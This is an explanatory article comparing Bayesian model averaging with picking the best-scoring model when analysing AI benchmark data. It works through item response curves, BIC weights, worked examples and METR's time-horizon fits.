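# Bayesian model averaging versus picking the best-scoring model in the analysis of AI evaluations

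## What is a model structure, and why can several fit the same benchmark data?

Bayesian model averaging is a way of drawing conclusions from data when several statistical descriptions of the data are plausible. The analyst works out the answer under each description, then averages the answers, weighting each by how probable its description is given the data. A simpler practice, called maximum a posteriori (MAP) selection, is to report only the answer from the most probable description. The two practices agree when one description is far more probable than the rest, but they can disagree when several have similar probabilities, which can easily happen with data from AI evaluations.

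An AI evaluation sets tasks for an AI system, such as a language model, and records how well it does. A benchmark is a fixed collection of such tasks with a rule for scoring them. Developers, governments and outside researchers use the scores to judge which system is the most capable, how fast abilities are growing and whether a system is safe to release. These judgements require more than reading the scores, as even the small table below shows. Its percentages come from *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of that system. Terminal-Bench and DeepSWE test coding, Humanity's Last Exam sets academic questions, and SRE-Bench tests the reverse engineering of compiled software. A dash marks a missing score.

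| AI system | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | DeepSWE v1.1 | Humanity's Last Exam | SRE-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 57.9 | 74.1 | 57.2 | 88.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37.3 | 72.7 | – | 55.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 55.8 | 67.4 | 65.0 | – |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 19.1 | 73.8 | – | – |

Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash have two benchmarks in common and each wins one, so which looks more able depends on how the analyst combines the scores. Averaging the two percentages puts Fable ahead, at about 62 to 46. But the four systems lie within 7 points of each other on DeepSWE and spread over 39 points on Terminal-Bench. If the analyst first rescales each benchmark so that the lowest of the four systems gets 0 and the highest gets 1, Fable averages 0.47 and Flash 0.48, and Fable's lead disappears. Each calculation relies on an assumption that the scores don't establish. The first assumes that a percentage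 point represents the same difference in ability on both benchmarks, and the second assumes that the gap between the lowest and highest systems does.

A claim such as "ability doubles every few months" also requires a unit in which "twice as able" is meaningful and a curve that links ability to time.

### Structure and parameters

The word "model" has two meanings here. In AI it usually means a system like GPT-6 Astra, while in statistics it means a mathematical description of how data arise. Calling the first an "AI system" and keeping "model" for the second helps avoid confusion.

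A statistical model has two parts. Its structure is its form: "scores rise in a straight line with ability" is a structure. Its parameters are the numbers that complete the form, such as the slope of the line. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used a structure that fits on one line:

score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

C is the capability of the AI system, D is the difficulty of the benchmark, and α is a slope that sets how quickly the score rises as capability passes difficulty. The function σ is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that keeps the result between 0 and 1. The data covered 179 AI systems and 38 benchmarks, which gives 179 capabilities, 38 difficulties and 38 slopes. Two of these values were fixed to anchor the scale, leaving 253 parameters. The model structure is the formula, which stays the same whatever values the parameters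 take.

Four structural choices matter most for AI evaluations. One is the number of abilities. Ho and colleagues gave each AI system a single capability for simplicity, while acknowledging that no single number really captures what a system can do. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) describes the alternative, in which each system has several abilities and each test item has a weight for each ability, so one item can draw on both mathematics and coding. These abilities are latent factors, which analysts can't observe directly and must infer from scores that rise and fall together.

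The success curve describes how the chance of success falls as tasks get harder. It may be a smooth S, a straight line with flat ends, or an S that levels off above zero because a system can succeed by guessing. The growth curve describes how ability changes over time. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted a sigmoid to data that the evaluation group METR had read as exponential growth, and found that the point where growth begins to slow had already passed.

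The last kind of model structure is the causal graph, a diagram whose arrows show what affects what. Reasoning and coding scores might rise together because better reasoning improves coding, because practice at coding improves reasoning, or because larger training runs improve both. A developer who plans to remove code from the training data would want to know which graph is right, since only some of them predict that reasoning will get worse.

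### Item response theory

Many of the success curves in this field come from item response theory, a family of test models that gives each test-taker an ability and each item a difficulty. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, uses the theory for its index of AI capabilities. According to its *Methodology*, the theory originated in educational testing, where it let examiners compare students who had taken different exams.

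The version that recurs most often is the two-parameter logistic. In the notation of *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025), with the subscripts dropped, it reads:

P(correct) = σ(a(θ − b))

Here θ is the ability of the AI system, b the difficulty of the item, and a its discrimination, which sets how sharply the item separates stronger systems from weaker ones. If an item has difficulty 1 and discrimination 1.5, a system of ability 2 answers it correctly with probability 82%, a system of ability 1 with probability 50%, and a system of ability 0 with probability 18%. If the discrimination is only 0.5, the probabilities are 62%, 50% and 38%, so answers to the item give much less evidence about which system is stronger.

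*Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) fits this curve and two related ones. The one-parameter curve gives every item the same discrimination. The three-parameter curve adds a floor to the success rate, to account for correct answers that come from luck or otherwise don't depend on knowledge. With a floor of 25%, as on a four-option question, the system of ability 0 above would succeed 39% of the time instead of 18%.

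### Likelihood, prior, and the score of a structure

The likelihood, p(D | φ, S), is the probability of the observed data D if the structure S and its parameter values φ are right. In item response theory, it is the product of the probabilities of the system's results on each item. If a system gets two items like the one above right and a third such item wrong, the likelihood of ability 2 is 0.82 × 0.82 × 0.18, or about 0.12, and that of ability 0 is about 0.03.

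The prior, p(φ | S), states how probable each parameter value was before the data came in. Multiplying likelihood by prior, and rescaling so that the total is 1, gives the posterior, p(φ | D, S), which is how probable each value is afterwards. To score the structure as a whole, the analyst averages the likelihood over all parameter values, each counted by its prior probability. This is the marginal likelihood:

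p(D | S) = ∫ p(D | φ, S) p(φ | S) dφ

The posterior weight of a structure is its probability given the data, which is proportional to its marginal likelihood times its prior probability.

An invented example shows why the averaging matters. System A solves 12 of 20 tasks and system B solves 15 of 20. One structure has a single success rate that both systems share, and the other has a separate rate for each. Every rate between 0 and 1 is equally probable beforehand. At the best-fitting rates, the data are 1.7 times as probable under separate rates of 60% and 75% as under a shared rate of 67.5%. Separate rates can never fit worse than a shared rate, because they can always be set equal. The marginal likelihoods, however, favor the shared rate. The probability of exactly these two counts is 0.0040 with a shared rate and 0.0023 with separate ones, because the second structure spreads its prior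 over many pairs of rates that fit badly. If the two structures have equal prior probabilities, the posterior weights are 64% for the shared rate and 36% for separate rates.

That is a near-tie, meaning that two or more structures have scores too close to tell them apart on the data. The choice between them affects the conclusion, because "B is more able than A" has a probability of 84% if the models have separate rates but is false if they share one.

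The integral is hard to compute for a model with hundreds of parameters, so analysts often use simpler scores instead. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) is −2 times the maximized log-likelihood, plus log n for each parameter, where n is the number of observations. In large samples, half the difference between two models' BICs approximates the log of the ratio of their marginal likelihoods. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) adds 2 for each parameter instead of log n, and is designed to assess how well a model predicts new data. Lower scores are better for both.

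The choice of criterion can decide which model wins. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) fitted item response curves to the answers of up to 192 AI systems on eight safety benchmarks. The one-parameter curve beat the two-parameter curve on seven of the eight benchmarks by BIC, but on none by AIC. On TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answering, it was 2,089 points better by BIC and 460 points worse by AIC, gaps too large to treat as a near-tie. The researchers kept the two-parameter curve because the fitted discriminations within each benchmark varied roughly tenfold, and that choice seems right. With about 170 systems, BIC's penalty is about five points per parameter, and the two-parameter curve has hundreds of extra parameters.

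Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line with flat ends in place of their sigmoid. In ten-fold cross-validation, which tests each fit on scores held back from it, the line explained 86.8% of the variance and the sigmoid 86.4%. The sigmoid had the better BIC, by 18 points. The implied odds of about nine thousand to one in its favour are hard to trust, because about five scores per parameter is few for a large-sample approximation and the formula treats all 1,324 scores as independent. The researchers concluded that the two curves performed about equally well.

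### Where near-ties come from

The most obvious reason several model structures can fit the same benchmark data is that there are few AI systems to test. Human test data often include thousands of test-takers. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues had 5,255 items but at most 192 systems, in what they describe as the largest psychometric analysis of safety evaluations so far. Extra items give a more precise estimate of each system's ability on a benchmark, but they do little to show how abilities correlate across systems, which determines how many abilities there are. A correlation of 0.5 measured on 20 systems has a 95% interval from about 0.07 to 0.77. With 134 systems, the number available for the study's analysis of latent factors, the interval still runs from 0.36 to 0.62.

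The shortage also makes the parameters unstable. When the same researchers split their systems into two halves, the 25 AdvBench items that discriminated best in one half kept only 28% of their discrimination in the other. Adding priors raised the figure to 68%.

Score tables are also mostly empty. Ho and colleagues' 1,324 scores fill about a fifth of the cells in their table, even after they dropped every system with three benchmarks or fewer. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), which builds a price index for AI services, has the same problem. No benchmark covers every system in its panel, some benchmarks drop out of use during the period it studies, and only ten benchmarks qualified as anchors to link older systems with newer ones. Two systems that never took the same test have to be compared indirectly, through other systems that share tests with them. A structure with one ability and a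 structure with two may then predict different values for the missing scores while matching every score that exists.

Benchmark scores are also noisy. Epoch AI runs most systems 16 times on GPQA Diamond, a science benchmark, to get a more stable average. It has also found discrepancies between its results and scores published elsewhere, which it attributes to differences in settings that testers often do not report. The scoring method adds further noise. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues put the same questions to the same systems again, the scored answers changed on a median of 2.8% of items on one benchmark and 25% on TruthfulQA, which was scored with a similarity measure.

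Noise in benchmark data makes it hard to tell similar curve shapes apart. A sigmoid and a well-chosen straight line with flat ends differ by at most 8 percentage points, while the typical prediction error in Ho and colleagues' cross-validation was about 10 points.

More data would ease all of these problems, but it cannot distinguish between structures that are mathematically equivalent. A mild form of equivalence involves only the parameters. In Ho and colleagues' formula, doubling every slope while halving every capability and difficulty leaves each predicted score unchanged. They removed this ambiguity by fixing the slope and difficulty of one benchmark, WinoGrande. Equivalence between causal graphs is harder to remove. The joint probability of a reasoning score and a coding score equals both p(reasoning) × p(coding | reasoning) and p(coding) × p(reasoning | coding), so an arrow from reasoning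 to coding fits any table of the two scores exactly as well as the reverse arrow. To choose between them, the analyst needs an experiment or an assumption from outside the table.

Finally, two structures can make similar predictions within the range of the data and different ones outside it. Suppose one quantity starts at 1 and doubles every year, while another starts the same way but levels off at 1,000. After five years they are 32 and 31, but after twelve they are 4,096 and about 800. Forecasts of AI progress can have this problem. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* reports four growth curves that fit the existing task data equally well but give different forecasts.

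### Two kinds of uncertainty

Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *HiBayES*, a statistical framework from the UK AI Security Institute, observe that most evaluation reports give no measure of uncertainty. They also distinguish uncertainty about parameter values, given a model structure, from uncertainty about the structure itself, meaning the process that produced the data. An error bar might cover either, but they consider the second more important.

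Published error bars usually cover the first. One of the framework's own examples shows how much the second can matter. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got about 47% of 1,257 coding items right and about 84% of 6,768 reasoning items. Pooling all the items as if they were alike gives an overall performance of 78%, give or take one point. The researchers' structure treats coding and reasoning as two draws from a wider range of domains, which puts the estimate of overall performance at about 66%, midway between the two scores, with an interval that spans both. Part of the gap depends on what "overall" ought to mean, and the pooled figure's narrow error bar doesn't reflect that uncertainty.

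More elaborate intervals can also leave out uncertainty about the model structure. METR (2026) estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. A time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which an AI system succeeds with a given probability, here 50%. METR obtained the interval by drawing random samples of its tasks and recomputing the horizon for each, so it reflects uncertainty about which tasks happened to be in the suite. But METR fitted the same form of success curve to every sample, so the interval would be no wider even if another form fitted the data equally well and gave a different horizon.

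## How do picking the best structure and averaging over many differ?

For AI systems A and B, which solved 12 and 15 of 20 tasks, a shared success rate had a posterior weight of 64% and separate rates had 36%. MAP selection keeps only the shared rate, so it gives zero probability to B being more able than A. Bayesian model averaging (BMA) multiplies 36% by 84%, the probability that B is ahead if the rates are separate, which gives 30%. Neither figure is a reason to prefer B, but the difference would matter to someone deciding whether to run more tests.

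### From weights to an answer

Call the candidate structures S_1 to S_K. The posterior weight of structure k is

w_k = p(D | S_k) p(S_k) / Σ_j p(D | S_j) p(S_j)

Here p(S_k) is the structure's prior probability, and dividing by the sum over all candidates makes the weights add up to 1. Let Q be whatever the analyst wants to know, such as the gap between two AI systems on a benchmark. Each structure has its own posterior for Q, which already allows for uncertainty about that structure's parameters. MAP selection uses the posterior from S*, the structure with the largest weight:

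MAP answer: p(Q | D, S*)

BMA uses all of the posteriors:

BMA answer: p(Q | D) = Σ_k w_k p(Q | D, S_k)

In *Bayes Factors*, a review of Bayesian methods for comparing models, Kass and Raftery (1995) say that this formula requires Q to be well defined under every structure. A gap in percentage points on a named benchmark means the same thing under any structure, but an AI system's "second ability" doesn't exist in a structure with one ability, so it can't be averaged across structures that include one. It is safest to average predicted scores, not parameters that share a name but change meaning from one structure to the next.

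If m_k and s_k are the mean and standard deviation of Q under structure k, the BMA mean is m = Σ_k w_k m_k, and the BMA variance is

Var(Q | D) = Σ_k w_k s_k² + Σ_k w_k (m_k − m)²

The first sum is the within-structure variance, the average uncertainty that would remain if the analyst knew the structure. The second is the between-structure variance, which measures how much the mean of Q varies across structures. MAP selection drops the between-structure variance and replaces the within-structure average with the variance of S* alone. Raftery, Madigan and Hoeting (1997), in *Bayesian Model Averaging for Linear Regression Models*, warn that relying on a single selected model understates uncertainty. It usually does, but the MAP interval will be wider if S* has a much larger variance than the other structures and they all have the same mean.

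### Weights from BIC, and a worked example

BIC can stand in for the marginal likelihoods, which gives approximate weights:

w_k ∝ p(S_k) × exp(−(BIC_k − BIC_min) / 2)

With equal prior probabilities, a structure 2 points behind the best-scoring one gets 0.37 times as much weight as the best one. A structure 6 points behind gets 0.05 times as much, and one 10 points behind gets less than 0.01 times as much.

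Suppose an analyst fits four structures to the same invented scores to estimate how far AI system A is ahead of AI system B. The structures have equal prior probabilities, and under each one the posterior for the gap is normal with a standard deviation of 1.5 points.

| Structure | BIC | exp(−difference/2) | Posterior weight | Gap, in points | Probability that A is ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
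| 1 | 1000.0 | 1.00 | 0.39 | +4 | 99.6% |
| 2 | 1000.8 | 0.67 | 0.26 | +1 | 75% |
| 3 | 1001.4 | 0.50 | 0.20 | −1 | 25% |
| 4 | 1002.0 | 0.37 | 0.15 | +2 | 91% |

With MAP selection, the analyst reports a gap of 4.0 points (95% interval 1.1 to 6.9) and 99.6% confidence that A is ahead. With BMA, the gap is 1.9 points (95% interval about −2.8 to 6.3), with a standard deviation of 2.4, and the probability that A is ahead is 77%. The apparent precision of the MAP figures depends on a structure that has about a 60% chance of being wrong, even if one of the four structures is right.

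The within-structure variance is 2.25 and the between-structure variance is 3.60, so differences between the structures' estimates account for over 60% of the total. More test items would reduce the within-structure variance, but they would reduce the between-structure variance only if they helped distinguish the structures. If each structure's estimate had no uncertainty and the weights stayed the same, the standard deviation would still be 1.9 points and the probability that A is ahead would be only 80%.

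MAP selection is also less stable. If the BIC of structure 2 fell by one point, to 999.8, it would have the best score. The MAP estimate would then drop from 4.0 points to 1.0, and the confidence that A is ahead would drop from 99.6% to 75%. The BMA estimate would only move from 1.9 to 1.8, and its probability that A is ahead would stay at 77%. A few different test items could shift BIC by one point, and so could the error in the approximation.

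Raftery (1995), in *Bayesian Model Selection in Social Research*, calls the BIC approximation simple and accurate, while Kass and Raftery (1995) call it rough. Both descriptions are fair. The approximation is close when the prior on the parameters carries about as much information as a single observation, but with other priors the error may not shrink as data accumulate. The error hardly matters when two structures' scores are 50 points apart, but it can change which structure ranks first when the scores are nearly tied.

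Kass and Raftery's reanalysis of Irish school records contains a real near-tie of this kind. Of 441 students who entered second-level education, 230 completed it. The researchers wanted to estimate how much better the odds of completion were at academic schools than at vocational ones, for students of high ability and high social class. They tried two S-shaped curves relating these factors to the probability of completion. The data favored one curve by a factor of only 3.7, which gives weights of 79% and 21% if the curves start out equally probable. But the best estimate of the odds ratio was 91 under the favored curve and 23 under the other. An analyst using MAP selection would report the 91 and leave out the roughly one-in-five chance that 23 is the better estimate. Analysts of AI evaluations face the same sort of choice between success curves.

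The stakes can be higher with causal graphs. Deleu (2024) warns in *Generative Flow Networks* that picking arbitrarily among equally good candidates could lead to unsafe decisions.

### Occam's window

Averaging over four structures is easy, but averaging over causal graphs is much harder because ten variables allow about 4.2 × 10^18 directed acyclic graphs. Madigan and Raftery (1991), in *Model Selection and Accounting for Model Uncertainty in Graphical Models*, proposed averaging only over the structures in "Occam's window". They discard any structure whose posterior probability is less than a twentieth of the best one's, by analogy with the 5% cutoff for statistical significance. With equal priors, this is a BIC gap of about 6 points. They also discard any structure with a lower posterior probability than a simpler version of itself.

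In the example above, all four structures pass the one-in-twenty test, because the weakest has more than a third of the leader's weight. But if structure 1 were a special case of the other three, the analyst would discard all three under the rule about simpler versions, and the answer would go back to 4.0 points and 99.6%. Kass and Raftery report that Occam's window often leaves only one or two structures. When it leaves one, averaging gives the same result as MAP selection.

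Madigan and Raftery argue that scientists drop theories that predict far worse than their rivals, and that an average should do the same. They therefore see the window as more than a computational shortcut, though they accept that the discarded structures may together hold a large share of the posterior probability. The statistician Edward George objected to this in a comment on *Bayesian model averaging*, the 1999 tutorial by Hoeting, Madigan and colleagues. If many similar structures share a substantial probability, each may be too improbable to enter the window, and the average will leave out all of them.

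George's objection seems right when the aim is to approximate the full average. For long lists, an alternative is a random walk that moves between neighboring structures and visits each in proportion to its posterior weight. Kass and Raftery cite a report that 10,000 steps or fewer are typically enough. An analyst comparing a handful of success curves or growth curves needs neither method and can keep every candidate.

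### When averaging changes nothing

MAP selection is adequate in two situations, according to Kass and Raftery. One is when a single structure has nearly all the posterior weight. If structures 2, 3 and 4 were each 10 BIC points behind structure 1, its weight would be 98%. BMA would then give a gap of 3.9 points with a standard deviation of 1.6, and a 99% probability that A is ahead. The practical decision would be the same as with the MAP results.

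The other situation is when the structures that matter agree about Q. If all four put the gap at +4 with the same standard deviation, the between-structure variance would be zero whatever their weights. The structures only have to agree on the question at hand. Madigan and Raftery analyzed six heart-disease risk factors in 1,841 men and found two leading graphs, with weights of 52% and 40%. The graphs differed on whether strenuous physical work directly affects the ratio of two blood proteins. But there was decisive evidence that a family history of heart disease was independent of the other five factors. An analyst could therefore safely use either graph for a question about family history, though the choice would matter for a question about physical work.

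Similarly, if one AI system ranks above another on benchmark data under every plausible success curve, the ranking holds even when the curves score almost equally well, though the size of the gap between the systems may still depend on the curve. Working out the answer under each structure before averaging is an easy way to find out whether the choice of structure matters.

### What the theory guarantees

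The main theoretical argument for BMA concerns the log score, which is the logarithm of the probability that a forecast gave to what happened. Higher scores are better, and a forecast scores very badly if it gave a very low probability to what happened. Fragoso and Louzada (2015), in a review of BMA, repeat the standard result that BMA has a higher expected log score than a single model.

The reasoning is short. Suppose that one candidate structure generated the data, and that the priors give the true probabilities of each structure and each parameter value. The BMA distribution, p, is then the correct distribution for the next observation, given the data so far. If an analyst forecasts with some other distribution r, the expected loss in log score is

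Σ_x p(x) log(p(x) / r(x))

This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is never negative and is zero only when r equals p. A single structure's forecast is one possible r, so on average it can't beat BMA.

The four-structure example shows how BMA's advantage arises. Suppose that BMA's 77% is the correct probability that A is ahead, and that someone later establishes whether it is. If A is ahead, the MAP forecast scores −0.004 and the BMA forecast −0.26. If A is behind, the MAP forecast scores −5.6 and the BMA forecast −1.5. The averages are −1.27 for MAP selection and −0.54 for BMA. MAP selection therefore scores better about three times out of four but worse on average, because its score is so low when A is behind. An analyst who checked only a few forecasts could easily conclude that picking the best structure works well.

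This result is an average over many possible data sets, so BMA can still score worse than the selected model on any particular one. A better log score also need not mean better yes-or-no answers. In the example, both analysts would bet on A. The guarantee also depends on the priors and on one of the candidate models being true. Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2018), in *Using Stacking to Average Bayesian Predictive Distributions*, consider BMA flawed when none of the candidates is true.

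### Tests on real data

Those conditions rarely hold exactly, so it matters how BMA performs in practice. In the 1990s Raftery, Madigan, Hoeting and others tested it in graphical models, linear regression and survival analysis, in work that Kass and Raftery summarize. The researchers split each data set in two, computed the posterior weights from one part (typically a quarter to a half of the data) and used the log score to judge predictions for the rest. On several data sets, averaging predicted consistently and substantially better than any single model. The gain from averaging was also larger than the differences between the good single models, which suggests that analysts had more to gain by averaging than by choosing more carefully.

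The people who ran these tests had also developed the methods, and an outside look at one of their examples was less flattering. Hoeting and colleagues used data on patients with primary biliary cirrhosis, a liver disease, and sorted 152 of them into risk groups. The statistician David Draper, in another comment on the tutorial, added standard errors to the results:

| Method | Death rate in the high-risk group | Death rate in the low- and medium-risk groups |
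|---|---|---|
| BMA | 81% ± 5 | 18% ± 4 |
| Structure with the highest posterior weight (MAP) | 72% ± 6 | 17% ± 4 |
| Stepwise selection | 75% ± 6 | 19% ± 4 |

The death rate should be high among the patients a good method labels high-risk and low among the others. The death rate in BMA's high-risk group was 9 points higher than in MAP selection's, but the standard error of that difference is about 8 points if the two groups are treated as independent samples. MAP selection did one point better among the other patients. Draper called this "hardly a rousing victory for BMA". He expected that repeating the random split many times would show a statistically significant but practically small advantage for BMA.

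Draper also asked what makes the gain from averaging large. The only obvious answer he knew was a low ratio of observations to predictors. In a study of body fat, he skipped selection and fitted a regression with all 13 available predictors to 142 people. Its 90% prediction intervals covered 86.4% of the 109 people he had held back. That was better than any of the standard selection methods that Hoeting and colleagues had tried, though not better than BMA. When he generated a data set ten times as large with the same means and correlations, coverage rose to 89.2%. With enough data, the problem that averaging is meant to solve had mostly disappeared.

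Benchmark data have fewer observations per parameter. Ho and colleagues' capability model had about five scores per parameter, while Draper's fit had about eleven people per predictor. If Draper's rule carries over from regression, averaging should matter more for AI evaluations than it did for the cirrhosis patients.

Tian, He and Ram (2012) compared the two approaches more directly in *Bayesian Model Averaging Using the k-best Bayesian Network Structures*. They generated data from a known graph with 15 variables and tried to recover its arrows, using either the single best graph or an average over the best 10 or 100. Averaging over more graphs never made the recovery worse. With 1,000 observations, going from one graph to ten clearly improved it, even though the ten graphs together held only about 0.002% of the posterior probability. The single best graph held about a tenth of that, so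 the most probable structure can still be almost certainly wrong. However, the test favored averaging because the true graph was among the candidates.

Evidence from other fields supports averaging, with gains that range from substantial to barely detectable. Most of this evidence comes from predicting held-back cases from the same population, whereas claims about AI often concern future systems or tasks longer than any in the data. No study appears to have compared how reliable the two methods' conclusions are on AI evaluation data.

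### Is BMA a way of combining models?

Domingos (2000), in *Bayesian Averaging of Classifiers and the Overfitting Problem*, found that Bayesian model averaging (BMA) had consistently higher error rates than other methods of combining classifiers, which are programs that sort cases into categories. Domingos traced these errors to BMA's strong tendency to overfit.

Minka (2002), in *Bayesian model averaging is not model combination*, replied that these results were unsurprising because Domingos had used BMA to combine models, which it doesn't do. BMA assumes that exactly one candidate generated all the data. The weights are spread out only because the data don't yet identify which one, and they concentrate on a single candidate as more data arrive. Minka calls this "soft model selection". Methods for combining models are instead based on the idea that several imperfect models may do better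 together than any of them does alone.

In Minka's example, a point belongs to a class if it lies inside at least two of three overlapping circles, and each circle on its own is a candidate rule for membership. A simple majority vote among the three rules is always right. BMA instead moves its weight to the circle that fits slightly better than the others, so its accuracy falls as the training data grow. Minka adds that if one candidate had an error rate of 20% and another 19.99%, BMA would eventually put all its weight on the second.

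Evaluation data can produce this effect quickly because they often contain thousands of item results. Suppose one structure gives each observed result a probability 0.1% higher than another does. After 1,000 results the odds in its favor are 2.7 to 1, and after 10,000 they are about 22,000 to 1. By then BMA and MAP selection give the same answer, although the two structures predict almost equally well.

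Minka's remedy is to apply BMA to combinations of the original models. In the circle problem, this converges on the majority vote. Another option is stacking, which chooses the weights to make the combined prediction as good as possible.

So the objection limits when to use BMA, but given Minka's reply, the method is still sound for questions where one candidate could be right and the others wrong, such as whether two AI systems have the same success rate on a set of tasks. It works less well when, for example, short tasks follow one success curve and long tasks another. Neither curve generated all the data, and more data will only shift the weight toward whichever curve fits slightly better overall. The analyst would do better to add a structure that allows both curves and weigh it against the other two.

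## How much do METR's time horizons and forecasts depend on the curve fitted?

METR's time horizons depend on the success curve fitted, and forecasts based on them also depend on the growth curve. For the best AI systems, changing the success curve lowers the 50% horizon by up to about a third, which is small compared with the other errors in that figure. Changing the growth curve moves a forecast by years, and one plausible curve gives no date.

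### From task results to a horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives a 50% and an 80% horizon for each leading AI system. The horizons published up to May 2026 are based on 228 software tasks in 79 families of related tasks, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026). The shortest tasks take a person about a second and the longest up to 30 hours. METR times software engineers on each task and uses the geometric mean of their successful attempts' times as the task's length. For 29% of the tasks, it has no usable measurement and relies on an expert's estimate. Each AI system attempts each task, typically eight times, and an automatic scorer marks every attempt as a pass or a fail.

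METR fits a logistic curve to each system's results:

P(success) = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here t is the length of the task, log is the natural logarithm, and h and β are the two parameters to estimate. The formula resembles the two-parameter item response curve, with log h as the ability and log t as the difficulty, except that the slope β belongs to the AI system instead of the item. When t equals h the chance of success is 50%, so h is the 50% horizon. Setting the probability to p and solving for t gives the horizon at any other success rate:

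horizon at p = h(1/p − 1)^(1/β)

80% horizon = h(1/4)^(1/β)

If h is 12 hours and β is 1, the 80% horizon is 3 hours. If β is 0.6, the curve is shallower and the 80% horizon is about 1 hour 11 minutes. This second curve is close to METR's fit for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in early 2026.

METR fits the curve by maximum likelihood, dividing each task's weight by the square root of the number of tasks in its family. A family of 16 similar tasks therefore counts as much as four unrelated tasks. METR fits each AI system separately, so one system's results don't affect another's curve.

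### Why failures on easy tasks matter

A logistic curve predicts a success rate very close to 100% on short tasks. With a horizon of 12 hours and a β of 1, the predicted failure rate on a one-minute task is about 1 in 700. AI systems sometimes fail such tasks, and each failure sharply reduces the curve's likelihood. With a β of 0.6, the predicted failure rate is about 1 in 50, so the same failure reduces the likelihood much less. A few odd failures on the easiest tasks can therefore push the fit toward a shallow slope. A shallow curve reaches 50% at a longer task length, and for the strongest systems the suite has no tasks beyond 30 hours on which failures could bring the curve down.

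In a March 2026 note on its modeling assumptions, METR changed all of Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes to successes and refitted the curve. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to over 2 hours, but the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. A measure of ability shouldn't fall when performance improves, so part of the 12 hours reflects the shape of the curve.

A mistake in METR's code had a similar effect. Until March 3, 2026, the code penalized steep slopes. Such penalties, a form of regularization, can steady estimates when data are scarce, but this one made every curve slightly too shallow. Correcting the mistake lowered the 50% horizons of recent systems by up to 20% and affected those of earlier systems less. Averaging over several curves would not have revealed the mistake if they had all used the same penalty.

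### Present ability under other success curves

The note tries eleven alternatives to METR's curve. One gives every AI system the same slope. Two cap the success rate at 99.5%, so that a failure on an easy task is never very surprising, and one of these also allows for similar results across repeated attempts at the same task. Two replace the logistic shape, one with a much thicker-tailed curve and the other with a Weibull curve, which statisticians use to study survival times. Two more minimize squared error instead of maximizing the likelihood, which limits the influence of any single failure. The other four follow the data without a fixed formula, the simplest being a rolling average over tasks of similar length.

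For Opus 4.6, the estimates vary by a factor of about 1.5 at 50% success and about 2 at 80%. Estimates for other systems generally vary less, because more of the tasks are too hard for those systems and their curves have data on both sides of the 50% point. Most of the alternative curves lower the 50% horizons of recent systems, by up to 35%, and raise the 80% horizons, by up to 100%. Averaging over the curves would therefore shift METR's estimate as well as widen its interval.

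The size of the shift depends on the weights. METR's note corrects four of the curves for errors in task length and gives the percentage change each time, from which it is easy to work back to the uncorrected horizons for Opus 4.6:

| Success curve | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 50% horizon after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, separate slopes (METR's curve) | 11.9 hours | 1.2 hours | 7.6 hours |
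| Logistic, 99.5% ceiling | 11.2 hours | 1.3 hours | 7.1 hours |
| Weibull | 11.2 hours | 1.1 hours | 6.8 hours |
| Logistic, shared slope | 8.4 hours | 1.6 hours | 7.9 hours |

With equal weights, the average uncorrected 50% horizon is 10.7 hours, about 11% below METR's figure.

Picking the best-scoring curve would move the estimate further. METR compared the curves by leaving out one family of tasks at a time, fitting each curve to the rest and predicting the results on the missing family. Tasks in the same family can be nearly alike, so leaving out whole families makes the test harder to pass by accident. The curve with one slope shared by all systems did best on both of METR's measures of error. METR interprets this to mean that estimating a separate slope for each system adds more noise than it is worth. But the Weibull curve, most of the logistic variants and one of the formula-free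 fits did similarly well. An analyst who reported only the best-scoring curve would give Opus 4.6 a horizon of 8.4 hours, 30% below METR's figure, because of a small advantage in prediction.

Later work supports the shared slope. Nguyen and Fithian evaluated held-out predictions for 26 AI systems on twelve scores, and the shared slope did better than separate slopes on eleven. They then dropped the assumption that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of task length. Two models that replaced the line with a flexible curve did better than the shared-slope logistic on all twelve scores, although the advantage was too small to establish for most individual systems.

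Nguyen and Fithian's flexible curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a half-hour task is barely harder for an AI system than one of a few minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one therefore requires much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The choice of curve matters most for GPT-4-era systems, some of whose 50% horizons under the flexible curve lie outside METR's 95% intervals. For the strongest systems, the flexible curves almost coincide with the shared-slope logistic, so whether to share the slope seems to matter more than further refinements of the curve.

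### Tasks and their lengths matter more than the curve

METR considers the choice of tasks a larger source of uncertainty than the choice of curve, and its numbers support this. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the 95% interval for Opus 4.6 as 5.3 to 66 hours, a twelvefold range. Like the interval for Opus 4.5, it covers uncertainty about the tasks but not about the curve. If each of the four curves in the table had an interval this wide, the differences between their estimates would contribute only about 4% of the variance of the average on a logarithmic scale, so averaging over success curves would leave the interval about as wide as before.

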